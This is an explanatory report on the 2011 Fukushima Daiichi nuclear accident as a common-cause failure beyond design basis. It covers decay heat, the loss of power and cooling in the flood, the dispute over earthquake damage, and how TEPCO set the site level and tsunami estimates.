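# Fukushima Daiichi as a common-cause failure beyond the plant's design basis

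## How a shut-down reactor is cooled, and what design basis and common cause mean

The Fukushima Daiichi accident began on 11 March 2011 at a six-reactor nuclear power station on the Pacific coast of Japan. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the station off from the electricity grid, and about fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the backup power and cooling equipment. The fuel in three reactors overheated and melted, hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 km. Much of the equipment that failed was there to back up other equipment that also failed, which makes the accident a clear case of common-cause failure, in which several safety systems fail from one shared cause.

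### Why the fuel stays hot

All six units were boiling water reactors, in which uranium fuel boils water inside a steel pressure vessel at about 70 times atmospheric pressure. The steam drives a turbine, and cold seawater then condenses it back into water for reuse. To shut the reactor down, the protection system pushes control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. At Units 1, 2 and 3 this happened automatically when sensors detected the earthquake, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 study *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for inspection.

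A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Splitting uranium leaves behind unstable isotopes, about 800 by Yoshida's count in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (2011), which release energy as they decay. Operators cannot stop this decay heat, even with the control rods, so they have to remove it.

Estimates of decay heat at the moment of shutdown are similar. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) gives up to about 6 per cent of the reactor's licensed power. Yoshida gives about 6.5 per cent, counting only the fragments of split uranium and not heavier elements such as plutonium, and Engineering Library's textbook account, *Decay Heat*, gives roughly 7 per cent. The heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, because the short-lived isotopes decay away and the long-lived ones remain. The textbook figures are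 about 2 per cent of full power within the first hour and 1 per cent within the first day. On Yoshida's curve, the heat falls to a tenth of its starting value after eight hours and to a hundredth after four months.

A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off around 10 megawatts when its output has fallen to one per cent, enough to boil away some 14 tonnes of cold water every hour. The three reactors that were running at Fukushima Daiichi all had a higher full-power output than that. If nobody replaces the water, its level drops until the top of the fuel is exposed. The metal tubes around the fuel then overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts.

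How soon the core is damaged depends on how long some form of cooling continues. The National Research Council estimates that core damage came four to seven hours after the earthquake in Unit 1, 36 to 40 hours after it in Unit 3, and 75 to 85 hours after it in Unit 2. In a separate analysis of Unit 2, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown* uses a melting time of about 80 hours. Unit 2's fuel had been cooling for more than three days and was producing well under 1 per cent of full power, but it still melted once the water stopped coming, so a system that cools the fuel for only a few hours delays the damage without preventing it.

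### The chain from the grid to the sea

Removing decay heat requires a source of electricity, a way to distribute it, pumps and valves that run on it, instruments for controlling them, and somewhere cold to send the heat.

Alternating current normally comes from the grid over several independent lines. If those lines fail, emergency diesel generators on the site start automatically within about a minute. According to the National Research Council, plants usually have at least two generators per reactor and enough fuel on site for several days. Fukushima Daiichi had thirteen generators for its six reactors. Current from either source passes through switchgear, the panels that route electricity to the equipment that needs it, so a pump loses power if the panel supplying it fails, even if the generators are working.

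Batteries provide a separate, much smaller supply of direct current. They can run selected valves, instruments, lights and communications for about eight hours, and chargers powered by alternating current keep them full. Without battery power, operators cannot read the water level in the reactor or open the relief valves from the control room. Opening these valves lowers the pressure in the reactor, which must fall below the pump's pressure before water can enter. The IAEA reports that on the evening of 11 March the pressure in Unit 1 was near 7 megapascals (70 times atmospheric pressure), while the fire pumps the staff hoped to use could inject water only below 0.8 megapascals.

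Electric pumps push hot reactor water through a heat exchanger, and seawater pumps on the shoreline carry the heat from there to the ocean, which engineers call the ultimate heat sink. Ten of the thirteen diesel generators also relied on seawater to cool their engines, while the other three, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled. When the grid was down, the seawater pumps depended on the diesels for power, and most of the diesels depended on the seawater pumps for cooling.

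The designers allowed for a period with no alternating current, called station blackout. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor rises into tubes under cold water, condenses, and runs back into the vessel by gravity. Its tanks held enough water for eight hours. The other units had a system called reactor core isolation cooling, in which steam from the reactor spins a small turbine that drives a pump to return water to the core. This system was designed to run for at least four hours. Units 1 to 5 also had a larger steam-driven injection pump, with about seven times the flow of the pump used in reactor core isolation cooling.

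These systems have two limits that mattered later. First, the turbine-driven pumps discharge their used steam into a pool beneath the reactor, which gradually heats up, and only pumps that run on alternating current can move that heat to the sea. Second, the steam-driven systems and the isolation condenser still need batteries for control. If direct current fails, a protective circuit can signal the valves on the steam lines to close. The circuit is meant to stop a leak if a pipe breaks, but in a blackout it can shut off the last working means of cooling. The National Research Council adds that once the valves inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor vessel) have closed, nobody can reopen them without alternating current. The outcome depends on which power supply fails first, since a valve that has already lost its power stays where it is.

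Eight hours was also the length of blackout that the plant's provisions covered, but the blackout at Units 1 and 2 lasted more than nine days. According to the IAEA, nuclear plants around the world allow for blackouts of 4 to 72 hours, and their designers set the figure mainly by how quickly they expect alternating current to be restored. The figure therefore depends on assumptions about repairs and the grid as well as on the plant itself.

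Some parts of the cooling chain are duplicated, such as the diesel generators, so the plant can lose one and still cool the reactor. But the generator, switchgear, pump and sea are linked in series, and the loss of any one stops everything after it. Extra generators therefore protect against a broken generator but not against a flooded switchgear panel. At Fukushima Daiichi, the air-cooled generators of Units 2 and 4 seem to have escaped the water, but their switchgear was in a basement and flooded.

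### Design basis, layers of defence and common causes

Engineers cannot design a plant to withstand every event, so they decide in advance which ones it must withstand. The IAEA safety glossary defines the design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding its authorised limits. Fukushima Daiichi's design basis included the loss of grid power, and the diesel generators started when the plant lost the grid on 11 March.

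An event is beyond design basis if it is more severe than those conditions or of a kind that they leave out. The tsunami was more severe. The IAEA gives 5.5 m as the maximum wave height that the plant's sea defences were meant to stop, and the largest wave ran up to 14 or 15 m. The loss of alternating and direct current together was of a kind left out. The operators of Units 1, 2 and 4 had no procedure for it, and their emergency manuals assumed a control room with working indicators. "Beyond design basis" means only that an event falls outside what the designers chose to assume. It doesn't imply that the event was very unlikely or that the designers chose well.

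Defence in depth is the answer that nuclear engineering gives to its own fallibility. Rather than trust one barrier, the designers put several in succession, so that if one fails another still prevents or limits the harm. The IAEA glossary sets out five levels:

1. prevent abnormal operation and equipment failure;
2. detect and control abnormal operation before it becomes an accident;
3. control the accidents that the design basis includes;
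4. limit a severe accident that has got past the third level;
5. reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material.

At Fukushima Daiichi, emergency core cooling was part of the third level, venting steam from the containment was part of the fourth, and evacuating the surrounding towns was part of the fifth. According to the glossary, the levels must be effective independently of one another. Five levels offer much less protection if they all need the same electrical panel. In an interview with Gil in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, Gustavo Caruso, the IAEA's director of safety and security coordination, described the tsunami as "bypassing several safety layers".

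Designers have two ways to keep a single fault from making a level fail. Redundancy means having more than one item for a job, such as two diesel generators for each reactor, and it protects against random breakdowns. Diversity means having items that work in different ways, such as an air-cooled generator next to a water-cooled one, or a steam-driven pump next to an electric one. It is supposed to protect against a flaw or event that would disable every identical copy at once.

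But diversity protects only against particular hazards. An air-cooled generator is an alternative if the seawater pumps fail. If water floods the basement where the switchgear stands, however, the air-cooled and water-cooled generators may be equally exposed.

In a common-cause failure, two or more structures, systems or components fail because of a single event or cause. The IAEA glossary lists design errors, manufacturing defects, maintenance mistakes and natural phenomena among the possible causes. Under its definition, the items need not fail in the same way. A flood that stops a seawater pump, shorts out a battery and ruins a switchboard causes a common-cause failure, even though it damages each item differently. When the items do fail in the same way, the glossary uses the narrower term common-mode failure.

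The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* mostly describes identical components that fail together because of vibration, heat, dirt or the same faulty maintenance. It warns that a reliability model that ignores such links can dangerously underestimate the risk. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, call these failures rare events that can significantly affect the availability of a plant's safety systems. Their rarity makes the risk hard to estimate from experience. Fukushima Daiichi was an extreme case because the equipment that failed together was of several types and spread over several buildings.

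Floods are especially likely to cause failures of this sort because of what engineers call a cliff-edge effect, in which a small increase in a hazard causes an abrupt, large loss of safety. Water that stops just short of a doorway does no damage to the batteries inside, but if it rises slightly higher, it runs down the stairs and reaches everything in the basement.

### The operator, the regulator and the inquiries

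The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and ran the plant and eleven other reactors at two other sites. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In 2012 the government replaced NISA with a new body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Before the accident, several organisations shared responsibility for safety, and Gil, summarising the IAEA's findings, notes that it was not always clear which of them had authority.

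Two Japanese inquiries did most of the investigating. The cabinet set up the first, usually called the Investigation Committee, in May 2011 under Yotaro Hatamura, an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up the second in October 2011, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Both finished in 2012. According to the National Research Council, both concluded that TEPCO had not prepared adequately for an earthquake and tsunami of this size. TEPCO also published its own investigation.

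The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, followed in 2015 with a study by about 180 experts from 42 countries. Its account of events is based largely on information from the Japanese government, the two inquiries and TEPCO, and the American study used much of the same material. Agreement between these accounts about what failed and at what minute is therefore often not independent confirmation, because they share a source. The IAEA also says it did not intend to settle who was responsible, so the lack of blame in its report does not mean it found no one at fault.

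The accounts broadly agree that the flood cut the power and that the loss of power led to the cores melting. Three larger questions are still in dispute. The first is whether TEPCO and NISA could have foreseen a flood of this size from what was known before 2011. The second is whether the main fault was the estimate of the wave, which was far too low, or the layout of the plant, which left pumps, panels and batteries where one flood could reach them all. The third is whether the lesson applies to artificial intelligence, where developers also use layers of safeguards and may have tested every layer only against the abilities they expected their systems to have.

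## What the flood disabled at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011

For about fifty minutes after the earthquake, the plant worked largely as designed. The reactors shut down, diesel generators replaced the lost grid supply, and operators began to cool the fuel. Then the largest tsunami wave arrived, and within five minutes Units 1 to 5 had lost all AC power.

### The first fifty minutes

The earthquake struck at 14:46, and the plant had lost all its grid power by 14:49. Seven transmission lines served the site, but six of them ran to the same substation 9 km away, and some stretches of pylons carried four lines. The shaking damaged switches and brought down a tower, and protective circuit breakers cut the lines. The IAEA blames the fallen tower for the loss of both lines to Units 5 and 6, while the Investigation Committee's *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*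 (2011) treats the exact cause as unknown. In either case, the earthquake had disabled all seven lines, a common-cause failure that happened before the flood.

Twelve of the thirteen diesel generators started within about a minute. The other, 4A, was out of service for inspection. (The number in each name is the unit, and the letter marks one of its separate power trains.) At Unit 1 both loops of the isolation condenser started automatically at 14:52. They cooled the reactor quickly, and the operators stopped them at 15:03 to stay within the plant's limit of 55°C an hour, which was set to protect the steel vessel. The operators then used a single loop, starting and stopping it three times between 15:17 and 15:34. At Units 2 and 3, operators started the steam-driven pumps of the reactor core isolation cooling system by hand.

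The Japan Meteorological Agency forecast a 3 m tsunami for Fukushima Prefecture three minutes after the earthquake. It raised the forecast to 6 m at about 15:15 and to 10 m or more at about 15:30. According to the National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, learned of the first two forecasts from television news and worried that the sea might damage the seawater pumps. Staff moved to higher ground. The first wave, 4 to 5 m high, arrived at 15:27, and the breakwaters held it back.

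### The main wave

The seawater pumps stood outdoors at 4 m above O.P. (Onahama Peil), a harbour datum about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. The buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 m above this datum, and the buildings of Units 5 and 6 on ground 13 m above it. TEPCO chose these levels when it cut the site out of a 35 m cliff.

TEPCO's *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* reconstructs the next few minutes from an offshore wave meter, 44 photographs, a computer simulation and the plant's electronic records. The times for Unit 3 below come from a companion TEPCO study, *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*. The wave times are approximate, and Unit 1's recorder stored only one reading a minute.

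| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:34:27 | The front of the second wave reaches the southern breakwater |
| 15:35:31 | Shallow water appears on the 10 m ground |
| 15:35:59 to 15:36:59 | Unit 1's seawater pumps and one of its two main emergency switchgear panels fail |
| 15:36:17 | Large-scale flooding of the 10 m ground begins |
| 15:36:58 | Unit 2's seawater pumps stop |
| 15:37:09 | Unit 5's seawater pumps begin to stop |
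| 15:37:40 | Generator 2A disconnects |
| About 15:38:40 | Generator 3A loses voltage |
| About 15:39:30 | Generator 3B disconnects |
| 15:40:02 and 15:40:13 | Generators 5A and 5B disconnect |
| 15:40:38 | Generator 2B disconnects |

Unit 1's two generators were still producing normal voltage at 15:36:59, when the recorder failed. According to the IAEA, the unit lost all alternating current at 15:37.

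Published figures for the height of the water differ because they describe different things. TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) gives an inundation height of 14 to 15 m across most of the seaward side of the main buildings. Inundation height is the level of the marks the water left, measured from O.P., so on ground at 10 m the water was 4 to 5 m deep. The Investigation Committee gives a wider range of 11.5 to 15.5 m for the whole area around Units 1 to 4, with 16 to 17 m at some points in the southwest corner. Around Units 5 and 6, where the ground was higher, the water reached 13 to 14.5 m but was no more than 1.5 m deep.

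The 13 m wave height given in many accounts is an estimate of the tsunami's height at the shore. The wave meter could measure only up to 7.5 m. Water can climb above its height at the shore when it runs into buildings and rising ground, so a 13 m wave could leave a 15 m mark on a wall.

The earthquake also lowered the coast, with the usual figure for Fukushima Daiichi being about 0.66 m. The National Research Council's *Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami and Impacts on Japanese Nuclear Plants* (2014) gives a maximum drop of about 1.2 m, further north near the Onagawa nuclear plant. This subsidence adds a small uncertainty to the published flood heights. TEPCO inferred a water level of about 15 m from its photographs, which show water almost covering a 5.15 m tall electrical room on the 10 m ground. If the ground had already sunk by 0.66 m, the true level was nearer 14.5 m. The subsidence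 also lowered the breakwaters by the same amount, but the main wave was far higher than they were.

### How the water got in

TEPCO found that the water entered the buildings through loading-dock shutters, staff entrances, ventilation louvres and equipment hatches on the ground floor, then flowed down into the basements.

At Unit 1, workers had opened a protective door at the loading dock for a scheduled job, and it was still open when they evacuated after the earthquake. The wave and its debris smashed the shutter that remained. Unit 1's main emergency switchgear stood just inside, on the ground floor, and TEPCO thinks it failed so early because the door was open. Placing the switchgear on the ground floor instead of in a basement wasn't enough to protect it.

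Water also came in by two routes that a stronger loading-dock door would not have blocked. Generator 3A drew its air through an intake low on the seaward side of the building. Its voltage collapsed about 45 seconds before its circuit breaker opened, which suggests that the engine itself failed. TEPCO attributes the failure to seawater running down the intake into the cylinders. At Unit 5, water marks around the cable openings in the basement electrical room suggest that water entered through underground cable ducts.

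### What failed and what stayed dry

The Investigation Committee and the IAEA agree on where each generator stood and on what stopped it.

| Generator | Location | Cooling | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B | Turbine building basement | Seawater | Both flooded, to about 1.5 m and 1 m |
| 2A | Turbine building basement | Seawater | Flooded, to about 1.3 m |
| 2B | Common pool building, ground floor | Air | Stayed dry; its switchgear flooded |
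| 3A, 3B | Turbine building basement | Seawater | Both flooded |
| 4A | Turbine building basement | Seawater | Out for inspection; flooded |
| 4B | Common pool building, ground floor | Air | Stayed dry; its switchgear flooded |
| 5A, 5B | Turbine building basement | Seawater | Both stayed dry; connected equipment flooded |
| 6A | Reactor building basement | Seawater | Stayed dry; lost its cooling water |
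| 6 HPCS (for one emergency pump) | Reactor building basement | Seawater | Stayed dry; lost its cooling water |
| 6B | Separate diesel building, ground floor | Air | Stayed dry and kept running |

Seven of the thirteen generators stayed dry, but only one of them kept supplying power. The other six were intact, but the flood had disabled equipment they depended on.

Generators 2B and 4B are the clearest cases of undamaged generators disabled by flooded electrical equipment. They stood on the ground floor of the building that houses the shared spent fuel pool, above the flooded basement that held their switchgear. Electronic records show that at 15:40:38 generator 2B supplied a spike of current, the sign of a short circuit, and its circuit breaker opened. Its voltage dipped, recovered and stayed normal for some time afterwards, so the engine was still running but could not deliver its power.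 TEPCO could not tell whether the short circuit was in the basement panel or in the next panel along the line, in Unit 2's turbine building. There are no such records for 4B because Unit 4's recording equipment was out of service for replacement.

The 6,900-volt switchgear received power from the generators, and the 480-volt panels distributed it to smaller equipment.

| Unit | High-voltage emergency switchgear | Low-voltage emergency panels | Batteries and their panels | Seawater pumps |
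|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost; ground floor | Lost | Lost; basement | Lost |
| 2 | Lost; basements | Two stayed dry on the ground floor | Lost; basement | Lost |
| 3 | Lost; basement | Lost | Stayed dry; mezzanine above the basement | Lost |
| 4 | Lost | Two stayed dry, one of them out for inspection | Lost; basement | Lost; two were away for inspection |
| 5 | Lost; basement | Lost | Worked; panels on the mezzanine, batteries in the basement | Lost |
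| 6 | Three panels stayed dry, one with a working generator behind it | Three stayed dry | Worked; panels on the mezzanine, batteries in the basement | Lost; one diesel's cooling system worked again by 18 March |

Of the fifteen high-voltage emergency panels on the site, only the three at Unit 6 survived. The loss of the other twelve probably mattered more than the loss of any generator. As the IAEA points out, Units 1 to 5 could not have used the grid even if it had come back that afternoon, because the panels that would have distributed the power were wet. The flood also reached two of the three switchyards and the transformers that brought in grid power. Repair crews with generator trucks had to look for working panels, and connected their cables to dry low-voltage panels at Units 2 and 4.

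The seawater pumps were the lowest and most exposed equipment, and the wave reached them first. Most stayed standing, but debris had struck them and seawater had got into their motor-bearing oil. Without the pumps, none of the six units could release heat to the sea by the normal route. Losing the pumps also stopped Unit 6's two water-cooled generators, which the flood had not reached. One of these, 6A, ran again on 19 March after operators found that its cooling system worked, so at least some of the damage was temporary.

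### Losing the batteries

Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their direct current over the ten to fifteen minutes after the flood because their batteries and panels were on the basement floor of the turbine buildings. Unit 3 kept its supply because its batteries and panels were on a mezzanine half a storey higher. The IAEA gives the same explanation for why Units 5 and 6 kept theirs, but by its own account only the panels there were on the mezzanine, and the batteries were on the basement floor. Higher ground and shallower water probably also helped at those two units.

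At Unit 1 the loss of direct current disabled the isolation condenser, the one cooling system that needed no pump. Shortly before the wave arrived, the operators had closed a valve in the working loop as a routine way to control the pressure, and they now had no power to reopen it. The loss of direct current also triggered the pipe-leak protection circuit, which signalled the condenser's valves to close. The valves outside the containment used direct current, while those inside used alternating current. The IAEA reports that investigators had not been able to confirm the positions of the valves inside.

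The operators could not see any of this because the control room had lost its lights, its readings of pressure and water level, and the lamps that showed whether each valve was open. At 16:42 a water-level gauge at Unit 1 came back for reasons nobody has explained. It showed the water about 2.5 m above the top of the fuel, down from 4.4 m before the earthquake. Fourteen minutes later the level had dropped another 60 cm and gone off the bottom of the scale, and by 17:07 the gauge had failed again. TEPCO had declared a nuclear emergency over the loss of emergency cooling. It withdrew the declaration for Unit 1 when the gauge recovered, then reissued it.

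At 18:18 some of the valve lamps came back on, showing that the condenser's outer valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam above the building, which suggested that the condenser was working, but the steam soon stopped. At 18:25 they closed a valve again without telling the plant's emergency response centre.

Meanwhile, the centre was worried about the wrong reactor, Unit 2, which was still being cooled. At 21:01 it warned the government that Unit 2's fuel would be uncovered by about 21:40, and at 21:23 the prime minister ordered everyone within 3 km to leave. Unit 2's steam-driven cooling system had been running when the power failed, and its valves stayed open because they lost power before any signal could close them. Staff did not confirm that the system was running until 02:55 the next morning, when they reached the pump room.

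The National Research Council estimated that Unit 3, which had battery power, suffered core damage more than a day before Unit 2, which had no battery power. The batteries gave Unit 3's operators information and control. The operators switched off less important equipment to save the batteries, and ran one steam-driven pump for about 20 hours and then another for about 14. Unit 2 lasted longer because its valves happened to be open, so its pump ran for about 70 hours even though nobody could control it.

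### The generator at Unit 6

Generator 6B kept working because it was air-cooled, its switchgear stayed dry, and it stood on the ground floor of its own building, where the water was shallow. TEPCO had added it in the 1990s, along with 2B and 4B, as part of its preparations for severe accidents. Air cooling was the design difference that mattered most on 11 March. According to the IAEA, TEPCO chose it for the three generators because the existing seawater cooling system had no spare capacity.

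Unit 6 never lost alternating current. Unit 5 lost it, but workers connected the unit to generator 6B overnight, using a link TEPCO had prepared years earlier for such an emergency. The National Research Council reports that they finished at 05:00 on 12 March, while the IAEA gives a time about three hours later. Unit 5 then had power for the pumps and valves it needed to cool its fuel. TEPCO had built such links only within pairs of units, so 6B could not supply Units 1 to 4.

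Units 5 and 6 were saved by their low heat output as well as by the one working generator. Unit 6 had been shut down since August 2010 and Unit 5 since early January 2011, so their fuel was producing much less heat than the fuel in Units 1 to 3. Pressure at Unit 5 took about ten hours to reach the level at which a relief valve opened automatically, and by then Unit 1's core was already damaged. The lower heat gave workers time to lay cables overnight, which they would not have had if the reactors had been at full power that afternoon.

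### Whether the earthquake had already done the damage

Not everyone accepted that the tsunami caused all of these failures. NAIIC, the parliamentary inquiry, would not rule out that the earthquake had damaged safety equipment at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. TEPCO acknowledges that some experts attributed the loss of emergency power to the earthquake. In 2016 a technical committee in Niigata Prefecture, where TEPCO has another nuclear plant, said that nobody had properly explained how the water reached the power equipment.

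There were reasons to suspect that the earthquake had damaged the plant before the tsunami reached it. The shaking at Units 2, 3 and 5 exceeded the maximum that engineers had calculated for the design earthquake by 15 to 26 per cent in one direction, although at Unit 1 it stayed within the limit. About a minute after the first shock, two workers saw water coming into the fourth floor of Unit 1's reactor building, which holds the isolation condenser's tanks. TEPCO's first account of the accident gave 15:35 as the arrival time of the second wave, but that was when the wave reached the wave meter, well offshore. Unit 1 might therefore have lost some of its power before the wave reached the plant.

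TEPCO's timing study responded to this last point. The photographs show the wave coming in, but the camera's clock was wrong. TEPCO therefore calculated how long the wave took to travel from the wave meter to the breakwater, between 57 and 70 seconds, and used the result to correct the clock by about seven minutes. A simulation gave the same correction. TEPCO later revised the study because it had used the wrong position for the meter, but the revised version still has the water reaching the site between 15:35 and 15:36.

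Its companion study compared when each piece of equipment failed with how far the water had travelled to reach it. The seawater pumps failed first, and equipment further along the water's path generally failed later. The TEPCO investigators also noted that no aftershock occurred at the times the power failed.

This evidence has weaknesses. TEPCO had an interest in the answer, had to assume which routes the water took, and used separate explanations for equipment that did not fit the pattern, such as the open door at Unit 1. The data are also poorest at Unit 1, where the question matters most. The first switchgear panel there failed during a one-minute window that began about 18 seconds before the large-scale flooding, so the records alone can't show whether the failure or the flooding came first.

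Even so, the evidence that the tsunami caused the blackout is strong. The generators had run for almost fifty minutes after the shaking, and those at Unit 1 still had normal voltage while the flood was under way. Earthquake damage would have had to stay hidden all that time and then cause failures at five units within minutes of one another, in roughly the order in which the water reached them.

Lesser earthquake damage is harder to rule out. The IAEA attributes the water on Unit 1's fourth floor to sloshing from the spent fuel pool one floor above during the earthquake, and it notes that no data show a leak from the reactor's pipes. The Investigation Committee found no sign of earthquake damage in the cooling systems that ran before the tsunami, but it could not rule out damage to those that had not run, and radiation kept investigators away from most of the equipment. A small leak at Unit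 1 would have shortened the time before its fuel was damaged, but it would not explain why five units lost alternating-current power within five minutes.

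## How the site level, the seawall and the design tsunami were chosen

In the 1960s, before it built the first reactor, TEPCO chose most of the heights that mattered on 11 March 2011: the level of the ground, the level of the seawater pumps, and the height of the tsunami that both had to stay above. It later raised its estimate of the tsunami twice but did not change the ground level.

### Lowering the ground

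The natural ground at the site was 30 to 35 m above O.P. TEPCO removed more than 20 m of soil and rock over a large area to create the main plant grade level, the finished ground on which the reactor and turbine buildings stand. This ground is at 10 or 13 m, and the seawater pumps were on a lower strip beside the harbour, at 4 m.

After the accident, TEPCO reconstructed its reasons for building on lower ground, partly by interviewing former employees. According to the IAEA's summary, a higher site would have saved money because it needed less excavation. But the condensers needed a constant flow of seawater, and on lower ground the pumps could be less powerful and would use less electricity for as long as the plant ran. Lower ground also gave easier access to the water intakes and the loading wharves.

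The third reason for the low level was that the engineers wanted to found the reactor buildings on mudstone, which was firmer than the clay and sandstone above it. The mudstone begins near O.P. −4 m and is about 400 m thick. Reaching it meant digging down 14 m from ground at 10 m, and would have meant digging down 34 m from ground at 30 m. The rock explains why the buildings went so deep, but TEPCO could have reached it from somewhat higher ground at a higher cost. The IAEA concludes that the main reason for the low level was the cost of supplying cooling water.

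None of these reasons concerned flooding. They could determine the site level only because TEPCO assumed, from recent historical records, that the sea would not reach the buildings. Its permit application described the area as one of the least earthquake-prone in Japan, using records of local earthquake damage that began in 1611. The design tsunami was just over 3 m high. Against that height, the main buildings had nearly 7 m to spare and the pumps less than 0.9 m. But a low estimate didn't force a company to build low. Tohoku Electric first estimated a tsunami of only 2 to 3 m for its Onagawa plant and still built on ground at 14.8 m.

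### What the seawall was for

Many accounts describe the tsunami as overtopping a seawall. *Implications of the 2011 Great East Japan Tsunami on sea defence design* (Raby, Macabuag and colleagues, 2015), for example, attributes the loss of the seawater pumps to overtopping of the plant's "sea protection wall". Such accounts suggest that TEPCO had built a barrier against tsunamis and made it too low.

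The plant's harbour had breakwaters that rose to 5.5 m. According to the National Research Council, their main function was to protect the harbour from storm waves. The council also lists a seawall at 4 m, but the pump yard behind it was at the same level, so the wall did not rise above the ground it protected.

During a typhoon in 1965, waves in water 10 m deep near the site reached 7.94 m, more than twice the height of the design tsunami. TEPCO told the IAEA that the breakwaters would damp such waves enough to keep the water in the harbour below 4 m.

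Breakwaters can protect a harbour from storm waves even with gaps for ships and water to pass through, because a storm wave lasts only seconds and little water enters before the level outside falls again. A tsunami wave usually lasts from several minutes to tens of minutes and can be many kilometres long, so the sea outside stays high long enough to fill the harbour through the gaps, even if no water comes over the top. For this reason, the National Research Council doubts that raising the plant's walls would have been enough to stop a large tsunami.

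Japan built some breakwaters specifically to protect against tsunamis. Raby and colleagues describe one at Kamaishi, further north, that stood in water up to 63 m deep and failed in 2011. Fukushima Daiichi had no tsunami breakwater. Its ordinary breakwaters held back the first wave on 11 March, but no one had designed them for a wave as large as the second.

### One reading from a tide gauge

TEPCO based its design tsunami on a single event. On 22 May 1960 a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, the largest ever recorded, sent a tsunami across the Pacific. On 24 May the water reached O.P. +3.122 m at Onahama Port, about 50 km south of the site, and TEPCO adopted that level unchanged for all six units. The National Research Council points out that the last digits are not significant for a wave metres high.

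The 3.1 m figure also depended on the tide when the wave arrived. The tsunami contributed about 2.2 m and the tide the other 0.9 m. The same wave would have reached 3.69 m at Onahama's mean high tide of 1.49 m. In the 1970s, TEPCO adjusted for high tide at Unit 2 of Fukushima Daini, its other plant on the same coast, but not at Fukushima Daiichi, where the adjustment would have used up about two thirds of the pumps' margin.

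Other designers in Japan also worked from recent history. The National Research Council reports that they based tsunami walls along the east coast on the Chilean wave. Raby and colleagues write that twentieth-century sea defences appear to have been sized for the tsunamis of the preceding decades.

The IAEA makes a narrower criticism. It says engineers elsewhere also used historical records, but allowed for the shortness of those records by increasing the size of the largest known earthquake and assuming that it would happen at the point closest to the plant, neither of which TEPCO did. However, the IAEA's guide to this practice dates from 1979, after all six units had their permits, so it is only indirect evidence of what a careful designer would have done in 1966.

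### The later estimates

TEPCO did not reassess the tsunami between 1966 and 2002. Once it started, the estimate nearly doubled.

| Year | Estimate (above O.P.) | Basis | What TEPCO changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.122 m | Level at Onahama Port in 1960 | Original design |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2007 | 4.7 m | Ibaraki Prefecture's disaster plan | Nothing |
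| 2007 | About 5 m | Fukushima Prefecture's disaster plan | Nothing |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | Raised the seawater pumps again |

The pumps were the obvious thing to change, because a 5.7 m tsunami would have covered their yard with 1.7 m of water. The IAEA could not establish whether TEPCO had raised the whole pumps or only their motors, or whether the work protected the cables and instruments that went with them. Both estimates were still well below 10 m, so TEPCO saw no need to protect the main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi. (Its 2008 trial calculations, which used other earthquake sources and gave up to 15.7 m on the site, led to no changes before the accident.)

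The new estimates did not change the licensed design tsunami, which was still 3.122 m in March 2011. TEPCO had made the estimates voluntarily and had not formally submitted them to NISA, the regulator, so NISA neither approved nor rejected them. NISA knew of the results. According to the Japanese reports that the IAEA cites, it considered TEPCO's countermeasures sufficient and had no authority to change the design basis of a licensed plant.

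Even so, many accounts give 5.7 m as the design basis. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* lists it as the "design-basis level in establishment permit". The figures in the same column for Fukushima Daini, Onagawa and Tokai Daini also match re-estimates from 2002, so the column heading seems to be wrong. A diagram in TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* probably added to the confusion by marking 5.7 m as the predicted maximum water level, although the company's estimate had been 6.1 m since 2009.

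The figure in the licence was a water level from 1960. TEPCO worked to a modern estimate of 5.7 m, which had never been formally reviewed.

### The JSCE method step by step

The 2002 and 2009 estimates both used a procedure written by a professional body, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE). Japan's safety guideline for nuclear plants called for designers to consider tsunamis but included no method for doing so. In 1993 a tsunami heavily damaged the island of Okushiri, and in 1998 seven government ministries and agencies advised coastal planners to assume the largest conceivable tsunami, not only those on record.

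According to a statement by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2012), the power companies commissioned it to develop a method the following year. It set up a subcommittee of academics and power-company engineers. The result was the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002), usually called the JSCE method. It has six main steps:

1. Find the historical tsunamis that affected the site most, and model the earthquake behind each one as a rectangular fault that slips by the same amount everywhere.
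2. Simulate these tsunamis and compare the results with the heights recorded along the coast, correcting the model until they agree.
3. Divide the sea floor into source regions and give each region a standard fault, with a magnitude at least equal to that of the largest historical earthquake there.
4. Vary the uncertain features of each fault, such as its position, depth and angle, and simulate the tsunami from every version.
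5. Take the version that produces the highest water at the site, and add the mean high tide.
6. Check that the result is higher than every recorded or calculated historical tsunami at the site.

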